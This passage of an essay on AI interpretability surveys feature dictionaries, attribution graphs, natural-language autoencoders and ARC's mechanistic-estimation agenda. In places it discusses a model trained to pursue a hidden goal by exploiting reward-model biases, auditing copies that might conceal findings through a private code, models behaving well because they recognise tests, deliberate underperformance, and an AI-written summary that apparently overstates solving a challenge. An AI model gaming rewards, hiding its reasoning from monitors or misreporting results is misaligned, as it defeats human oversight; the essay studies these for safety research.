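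Olah reports that families simplify some circuits in the early layers of image classifiers by as much as a factor of 50. There is also evidence of larger-scale structure. When a network's architecture has separate branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, and a small experiment found signs of the same grouping in a network without branches. Superposition may hide this kind of order in language models, because a network performs best when the features it overlaps are unrelated. Most of the known examples come from image classifiers, and nobody has measured a 50-fold simplification in a large language model.

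Grouping features into a family compresses their description. The sentence about words and languages summarizes its 50,000 features as the rule for modular addition summarizes its table, and a few features that don't fit the pattern would have to be listed as exceptions. In practice, then, people on both sides are looking for the same structure. They disagree about the value of a long list without it. On the compression view, such a list gives no understanding, while on the enumerative view, an auditor could still use it with more work.

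### Reading the list

In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. At ten seconds per feature, one person would need about 94,000 hours to read it, or 47 working years of 2,000 hours each. A hundred people could finish in six months. This is a large project, but a big AI company could afford it.

Ten seconds is enough to label a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but not enough for many features in a model's middle layers. To label these, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had to look at the texts that activate a feature, the words it makes more likely and the other features it connects to. The table shows how the amount of work changes with the time per item and with what someone has to read.

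| What someone reads | Time for each | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million features | 10 seconds | 47 |
| 34 million features | 5 minutes | 1,400 |
| Families, if they shorten the list 50 times | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Every pair of features | 10 seconds | 800 million |

People could therefore feasibly read the features, but not all the possible connections between them, and the footnote's claim is about those connections. A computer would have to pick out the connections that matter. Each new model also needs a new list, although Olah hopes that many features recur across models, so that people would not have to start again each time.

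Having AI write the labels is an obvious way to save labour. In the usual method, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. Another model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will activate in new texts. If the predictions are accurate, the description probably is too. Olah cites a 2023 paper by Bills and colleagues as an interesting proof of concept for automating interpretability.

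In 2025 automatic labeling and grouping still produced worse results than human work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with an automatic label, but they generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group related features automatically, but no method could make all the groupings they needed. In the odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues published in 2026, the language model judge also made many mistakes, even on the most readable pieces of the weights, though some of the mistakes may be due to the pieces rather than the judge.

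*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that does not use a dictionary. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives a recorded activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text the model was processing, then reward the first copy for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions capture 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries, and 60% to 80% by the end.

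The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false. If the text is about a historical dynasty, a description may mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme of such claims is usually right even when the detail is wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They used the method in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model had sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

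That is an impressive diagnosis, and the faulty examples confirm it independently. But the enumerative plan was attractive because a dictionary is a fixed list, so one can at least try to say something about every entry. This method loses that advantage because there is no fixed list of the paragraphs a language model might write, and so no defined set for a claim about all of them to cover.

### Should one AI system audit another?

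Olah has reservations about automating interpretability, even if it works. Olah admits to a partly aesthetic dislike of interpretability that resembles the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which was done by computer and was too long for people to follow. The more serious worry is whether we should trust the model that does the auditing. There may be ways around this problem, but Olah suspects that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods, and an audit is most useful when those methods have failed.

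The 2026 method is a concrete example of this worry, because the writer and the reader both begin as copies of the model under examination. If training has taught that model to conceal something, the copies may conceal it too. The reconstruction score doesn't require the paragraphs to be readable, or even related to the meaning of the activations, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in practice by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the writer for drifting from them. They also check their conclusions with other methods, which seems to me the more important safeguard.

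Olah suggests a compromise in which AI does much of the work and people verify the important parts, but it is hard to know which parts are important. Suppose a person checks 3,000 labels chosen at random, which takes about eight hours, and finds no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, but a dictionary of 34 million features could still contain up to 34,000 wrong labels. Spot checks are a good way to measure the average quality of a list, but the plan depended on using the list to make claims about the worst case.

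### Learning from a model without running it

The microscope view does without a complete list, and "microscope" has two meanings here.

In an older use of the microscope metaphor, people inspect a model to learn about the world. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls one such proposal "microscope AI": train a model to predict some body of data, then study what it has learned instead of letting it act. People would use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. Olah's related reason for asking how language models store facts was that it might be useful to get at a model's knowledge without relying on the model to be truthful. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), interpretability methods have already been used in medical imaging and genomics, and could give new insight into the science that a model has learned.

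Studying a model to learn about the world doesn't require understanding much of the network. If a biologist finds an unknown pattern in a genomics model, an experiment can show whether the pattern is real, even if the biologist ignored the rest of the model. This use does favour short explanations, because ten million features don't help a scientist much if they want a theory. As a safety proposal, the main weakness of only studying models is economic, because companies build most language models to do work such as writing software and answering customers.

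### Tracing a single run

In the newer sense, the microscope shows how a model produced one particular output. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. Anthropic reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

An attribution graph revealed the two paths. It is a diagram of the features active in one run and their effects on each other. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a transcoder to stand in for the layers that process each token separately. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.

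When the transcoder replaces those layers in the running model, errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller research model, the substitute and the original gave the same most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the researchers had left out any on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

They therefore correct the substitute on the prompt they want to explain by adding an error term at each point, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, to their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

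With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Each arrow in the graph is an effect on a feature, and the feature's total input is the sum of the effects that reach it, including those from the error terms. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80% of the behaviour the full graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain. A researcher labels the important features by hand and groups those that play the same role.

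The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The step through Texas was therefore part of how the model got its answer.

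In a more worrying example, other researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. It exploited the biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model added such verses even though nobody had trained it to. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the reward model's biases that was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one when they gave the model the same messages without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and a few related ones reduced the probability that the model would begin the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

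The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another of the supposed biases. In this graph, the bias features played only a small part. Most of the effect came directly from ordinary cooking features, probably because the researchers who built the model had rewarded it for putting chocolate in recipes. A list of features would have included the bias features in both cases, but tracing was needed to show how much they mattered in each.

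### How far one can see

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, but follow-up tests took additional time. Reading the 2024 dictionary would take 94,000 hours. At two hours per prompt, the same time would cover 47,000 prompts and give satisfying insight for perhaps 12,000. A popular chatbot gets far more messages than that every day, so people have to choose which runs to look at, and the method doesn't include a way to choose them.

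Lindsey and colleagues found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. They also warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Both points are compatible with the microscope view, because finding a hidden goal in one model is useful even if the same method would have missed it in another.

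The enumerative view needs more, because it needs connections that hold in every run. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these from the weights between transcoder features, and ran into interference. Millions of features share the same space, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. To filter out these meaningless connections, the researchers multiplied each weight by a factor that depends on how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together in a sample of text:

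adjusted weight from s to t = weight × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features. The adjusted connections were much easier to interpret. But if two features are never active together in the sample, the adjusted weight is zero, however large the original weight was. Suppose a deception feature and a feature that shapes the model's answers are active together only on a rare phrase that isn't in the sample. The adjusted weights would show no connection between them, and the original weights would show it among a great many meaningless ones. For now, someone who wants to make the footnote's claim has to choose between a readable list of connections and one that doesn't depend on the data.

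Researchers have made single runs easier to inspect since then. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let anyone draw attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (Anthropic, 2025). The natural language method of 2026 gives a quicker view of a run and has confirmed at least one earlier result. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same plan in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and made similar changes, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

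*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) suggests which parts to inspect first. It describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the difference between a plan that a person can describe and the brain activity that adjusts the person's posture. In 2021 Olah had imagined finding something roughly like this, a part making up 0.1% of a model where any deliberate attempt to mislead people would have to show up. If deliberate deception depends on such a small set, an auditor could read that set first and leave most of the network alone. The auditor could still miss a habit that never passes through the set, such as recommending chocolate for soup.

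## Explanations written for machines to check

Every explanation so far has needed a reader, either a person or a language model used in place of one. Some researchers drop that requirement. They think an explanation can be as long as the network itself and mean nothing to a human reader, provided it is written in a formal language and computers can find and apply it with a reasonable amount of computation. The strictest explanation of this kind is a mathematical proof.

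### Proving that a small network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest number in a list of K numbers. Each transformer had only a single layer of attention heads. For each one, they looked for proofs that it gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

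A computer can always prove such a claim by running the network on every list and counting the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. It is manageable for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, since there are 64⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million, but there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers. The shortest proof is that accuracy can't be below 0%, which is true but useless. Finding a proof between these extremes requires knowing how the network works.

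An attention head divides its attention among the numbers in the list, and each number influences the answer in proportion to its share. Suppose we suspect that larger numbers get more attention and that each number raises its own score as the answer. Then we can check 2,016 pairs of numbers instead of 16.8 million lists. For each possible largest number and each smaller one, we work out how much attention the smaller one could take and how far it could push the output toward a wrong answer. If the largest number still scores highest alongside the smaller numbers that interfere most, the network is right on every list with that maximum.

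Without the theory about attention, we wouldn't know which pairs to compare. If the theory were wrong, or right only for some lists, the proof would still be valid but would guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network has. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs, and that they could use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation was. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can grade explanations from any source, because it only needs a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guarantee. Grading explanations by proof also helps the compression view with its ZIP file problem, since zipping the weights doesn't make it easier to prove something about the network's answers.

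The evidence comes from a toy task, and Gross and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what each number contributes once it receives attention, and the proofs taught them nothing new about the networks. Yip and colleagues, again including Agrawal, later applied the same standard to the main processing layer of modular addition networks, a kind of layer the networks in the 2024 paper lacked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) among those who have developed the method.

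The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Every part of a network slightly disturbs the others, often in ways unrelated to the task. A proof has to cover the case where all these disturbances push in the worst direction at once. Suppose 100 of them can each move the score of the right answer by one point, up or down. In the worst case, they lower it by 100 points. If their directions are independent, like coin tosses, the total is typically about 10, and it passes 30 less than once in 300 cases. A network whose right answers lead by 50 points would then almost never make a mistake, but the proof would fail. In a network with many layers, the worst case for one layer also becomes the starting point for the next.

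### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* observes that it is hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect otherwise.

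ARC therefore proposes to assume by default that there is no structure, and to make the best estimate that accounts for whatever structure someone has pointed out. It first called the result a heuristic explanation. The resulting number is a mechanistic estimate, meaning that it is calculated from the network's structure instead of by sampling its outputs, and that it can be revised when someone finds more structure.

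Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 430. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers it to about 1.32 times the original. The final figure matches the counts very well, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

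Interpretability researchers often make the same kind of assumption without stating it. If a curve neuron in an early layer of an image classifier excites a curve neuron in a later layer, they conclude that the early neuron helps the later one detect curves. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the effect, but researchers assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

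ARC tried the approach on the network from the 2024 paper. It followed roughly the same analysis as one of the proofs but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs had. But the estimate comes with no guarantee, because if training has left a hidden mechanism that nobody has identified, the default assumption is wrong and the estimate will be too. ARC proposes searching for structure while the model trains, so that the explanation can cover whatever mechanisms training produces, including any hidden triggers.

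### Counting surprises

A search needs a way to score what it finds. ARC's score, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a fact still is once we have the explanation, and adds the surprise in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit.

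ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND and OR gates, and there are NOT gates on some of the connections. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

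Someone might notice that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At the inputs, wherever one half of the circuit has a NOT gate, the other half doesn't, and at every later connection the two halves match. Checking the 15 pairs of connections takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, so the probability of TRUE rises from 75% to about 78%, which saves only slightly more than 15 bits.

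Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Checking the seven pairs takes seven bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this pairing means that the two halves always give opposite answers, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". So for any input, one of them is true, and there is no surprise left.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
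|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

We can also tell that the search for an explanation is over. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other half its opposite. A random circuit of this shape would have all 23 matching features about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries, so the explanation accounts for all the selection that went into the circuit. For a trained network, the selection is whatever training did to the weights, and it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

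The third row of the table is less encouraging for automatic search. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that improves the score. The pattern of NOT gates is half of the full explanation, but it alone improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that follows small improvements might never get past a point like that.

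The sum closely resembles the one in the minimum description length principle, so ARC's view is a form of the compression view that doesn't need a human reader. ARC also accepts lookup tables more readily. Where a network has memorised facts, ARC prefers an explanation that uses any regularity the network has learned, if this lowers the sum. If nothing lowers it, "the lookup table explanation is good enough". By this standard, a table of 12,769 answers is a poor explanation of a network that has learned modular addition, but a good one if the network has memorised random answers.

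### Finding an explanation nobody can read

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argued for giving up readability in an early ARC essay, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a security camera. It may do so because it predicts that a person will be standing there, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture. For safety, the explanation has to distinguish these two cases, but it doesn't have to be small or readable by humans. Christiano considers it significantly harder to find an explanation that humans can understand than to find any explanation at all.

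If we can formally define an explanation and score it, finding one becomes a search problem, much like training. The simplest hope is that explanations are no bigger than the models they explain. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A person couldn't understand an explanation that size, but a computer could search for it while training the model. Each time training changed the model a little, the search would need to find a change to the explanation no larger than the change to the model.

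Christiano rejects this simple hope, using the Game of Life as a counterexample. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But to explain why something happens on the grid more often than chance, we might have to describe a particular pattern of 250 cells, which can take more bits than the rules. Other explanations could be longer still, without limit.

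There may still be a limit on how much computing it takes to find the explanation. Suppose two distant spots on a random grid keep lighting up one after the other. The cause is a glider, an arrangement of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can produce a noticeable correlation only if they appear often, and on a random grid they appear by chance. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a square of 25 cells, so a given one appears at about one position in 2²⁵, or 34 million, and more form as the grid develops. A program that uses as much computing to examine random patches as the game uses to run the grid should therefore find gliders too.

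Christiano conjectures that explaining a model is no harder than finding and running it. A 250-cell pattern seems to challenge this, since a pattern that size would almost never appear by accident. But for the same reason, it would rarely affect anything unless the rules tended to produce it or someone had put it there. If training introduced it, a program that monitored the training might detect it when it appeared.

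In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano separates two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the thing it explains, which Christiano gives less than even odds. The argument for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics, where people have found thousands of surprising facts by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated things, so perhaps it can also find explanations for them.

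In the discussion under the post, someone asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like and whether it would contain the rules of chess. ARC replied that the explanation might help to extract the rules if someone had a precise question to which they were the answer, but it would never teach a person chess. Though nobody could read it, the explanation would make certain questions quick to answer. If the program sometimes decides to play badly, the explanation won't contain the word "trying", but an estimate of the program's chance of winning will fall in exactly those games. To detect an attempt to seize power, one would estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and watch for a jump in that probability.

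People still have to choose the questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists "something to align to" among the things ARC's plan needs, meaning a precise function, however slow to compute, that scores what a model does. An auditor who enumerates a model's features might find one that nobody thought to look for, whereas an estimator can only be used on questions that someone poses, although these can be very broad, like the one about an investigation.

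### Competing with sampling

Since 2025 ARC has judged its estimates against sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. If we run it N times, the average squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that we can always do at least as well, in about the same computing time, by reasoning from the weights with advice about the network's structure. The advice may be about as long as the weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

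The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC admits it can't define exactly. Suppose an estimator has found no structural reason for a network ever to output 1, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average output at about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has the results for those 100 inputs and no structural reason to treat the others as similar. The reason for this strictness is that a model may behave well in tests because it recognises them. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation can answer correctly.

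An example illustrates why reasoning should be able to keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, when a naive estimate would be 50%. Noticing the difference takes about 10,000 samples. The gap is too big to be an accident, so something must cause it. Perhaps the circuit depends only on its first ten inputs and outputs TRUE on 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them. The advice then needs to mention only those ten inputs, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases itself.

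As first stated, the principle allowed the advice to simply contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to do well on a question drawn at random from a set too large for the advice to list all the answers. In a version closer to practical use, a second program watches the training run and writes the advice in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

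Unlike a proof, the advice doesn't have to be checkable. ARC gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random settings and keeps a very unusual one. A program that monitored the training can report that the setting is unusual, but there may be no short way to demonstrate this to anyone who didn't see the training. Requiring a check could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. Anyone who uses the estimate therefore has to trust the procedure that produced the advice.

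Winer connects the word "mechanistic" with the reason for distrusting a list of parts, which is that deception, like any thinking, depends on how the parts interact. No single neuron can be deceptive, so examining a network one neuron at a time can't show that it is honest. Winer wants pieces that are simple and also statistically independent of each other, so that they can't "conspire". This is a stronger condition than being understandable one at a time, and it would apply to features as much as to neurons.

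In May 2026 ARC beat sampling for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, with random, untrained weights. The method describes each layer by the means and variances of its activations, the correlations between them, and more complicated statistics of the same family, and calculates from the weights how these change from one layer to the next. For instance, many hidden units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If the inputs to such a unit follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate its average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, without running the network.

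ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to make the code fast. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC and the competition site AIcrowd set up a contest to improve on it. The second phase, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used random networks 16 layers deep and had a deadline of 17 October 2026.

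ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights. In a random network the simple statistics capture nearly everything, but training can make a few of the complicated ones important, and the advice would have to specify which ones. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

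### The network with 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks released in January 2026, shows how difficult it is to write explanations that machines can check. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and carry out simple tasks. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has ten parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that guarantees a right answer. In the other two, they should be equal and are, to within one part in 2¹¹. This mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers and causes about one error per 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000 inputs, which is very close to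 the measured rate. Estimating the error rate equally well by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the coefficients that differ, and 22 for the two pairs that nearly match. ARC thinks this plausibly equals the amount of selection that training did, and so counts the network as fully understood. But ARC wouldn't accept the same kind of account for a deep network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a list of them would soon contain more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, even though anyone could understand each region.

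The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It considers the network more or less understood. The analysis enabled the researchers to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

They could not fully explain the third network, which has 432 parameters and 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, but they worked out what several neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the list begins 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sum is always the current maximum.

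Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number, which is 5 − 4 = 1 after these three inputs. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before last, so it holds 4 − 4 = 0. The two values differ because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 4, so the 5 must be the largest number and the 4 the second largest. Neuron 1 leaves out the number one place further back. The researchers used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

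The trained network has only 16 neurons and gets 95.3%, but the researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to the ones in their own design. They identified five neurons, but their descriptions of these are approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Most of the other 11 have dense connections to each other. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because nobody could use it to calculate the 95.3%, though many interpretability papers would present five identified neurons and a working reconstruction as a success.

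ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. To rule out success by luck, the method must also work on average for copies of the network with noise added to the weights. Participants soon described more of the neurons, but meeting the challenge also requires using such a description to estimate the accuracy. In mid-2026, in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Christiano presumably meant success with a method that scales, not analysis by hand.

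A commenter replied that the challenge had been solved, in a summary written by the AI model Fable. It reports that the accuracy of the 432-parameter network is 0.953019 both when calculated from the weights and when estimated by sampling. Such exact agreement is suspicious, because an independent sample would need around 180 billion runs to settle the sixth decimal place. Most likely, both figures come from the same set of sampled inputs, sorted in two different ways. The summary also doesn't compare how much computing the two methods need or report results for noisy copies of this network, which the challenge requires, and the code is private, so ARC's challenge still seems to be open.

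### Facts that the network can't explain

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of doubts about its plan. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) questions the belief the plan is based on, that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement. The twin prime conjecture fits this belief well, but the Hadamard conjecture may not. It holds that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with +1s and −1s so that all its rows are perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues looked for a simple reason and didn't find one.

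Matolcsi worries more about facts that a model picks up from its training data. If someone types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The reason lies in American politics rather than in the network, so an explanation of the network has to take the fact as given. But then we might also take it as given that the model behaves nicely whenever a test calls for it, which would explain nothing. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

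A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. If the scoring rule rewards deeper explanations, the search might also use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything to do with deception. Matolcsi's former colleagues hoped a scoring rule could direct the search to what matters, but nobody knew how to write one.

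Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC used to allow some logical facts to go unexplained, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now it aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to take as given only facts about the data, which should be as simple as possible. One such simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which the model stores in a few parameters. The claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model, so a method that favors simple facts would never take it as given. ARC now wants one explanation, about as long as the model, that covers all the structure the model gained in training. The estimator handles the details that have no structure, and it can compute for longer if someone wants a more exact answer.

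This is a better answer than a line drawn by hand, but it depends on a search that can separate facts about the data from the mechanisms that use them, and ARC hasn't built one yet. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. A different commenter argued that a well-designed search could copy the trade-offs made in training, which are already the right ones: "Obama" is stored as a bare fact, while knowledge about falling fruit is compressed. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training only has to account for what helps the model perform, while ARC's search must also explain scheming, even where scheming doesn't improve performance.

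Some of Matolcsi's objections are practical. The explanation has to grow alongside the model from the start of training, so a company that builds new products on a base model from 2024 might have to start from scratch. Models also use other agents. We explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent people are employed to stock them, and explaining an AI system that hires people or designs other systems would take similar steps. But if the whole explanation is that a competent system wants the cameras to show a diamond in the vault, we can't tell whether it guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Christiano agrees that ARC's methods can't guarantee that whatever an aligned system builds will also be aligned.

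Matolcsi thinks the full plan has roughly no chance of working, and recalls that people at ARC usually gave it 10% to 20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also accepts that the new answers make the plan more ambitious, because they move the difficulty to the earlier step of explaining networks whose task is purely computational. The network with 432 weights is an example, as it has learned nothing about the world and its task can be described in one sentence.

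## How short a faithful explanation can be

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in a comment on one of Lee Sharkey's posts that a ten-terabyte model may need a manual of about ten terabytes, which would fill about 10 million books as long as *Moby Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books, presumably because a manual can use a word like "French" without explaining it. At 250 words a minute, each book takes about 14 hours to read, so one person would need about 700 working years to read them all.

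Sharkey found the size reasonable and expected AI systems to do most of the reading. Greenblatt thought this plausible, and probably necessary for anyone who wants to explain a whole network from the bottom up, but said researchers should then admit that an account can be sparse, have a short description length and still be huge in absolute terms. Greenblatt also mentioned that researchers could make the account smaller by accepting some inaccuracy, or by storing it in a form that lets software generate a page only when someone asks for it.

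The estimate assumes that a full explanation will be about as big as the file. Several recent papers try to prove how short an explanation can be.

### What an exact explanation has to contain

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function, g, which should approximate f and be simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures the complexity of each function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity K. The central theorem is that if K(g) is clearly smaller than K(f), then g gives a different output from f on at least one input.

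If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. That is impossible, because that program is shorter than the shortest program for f.

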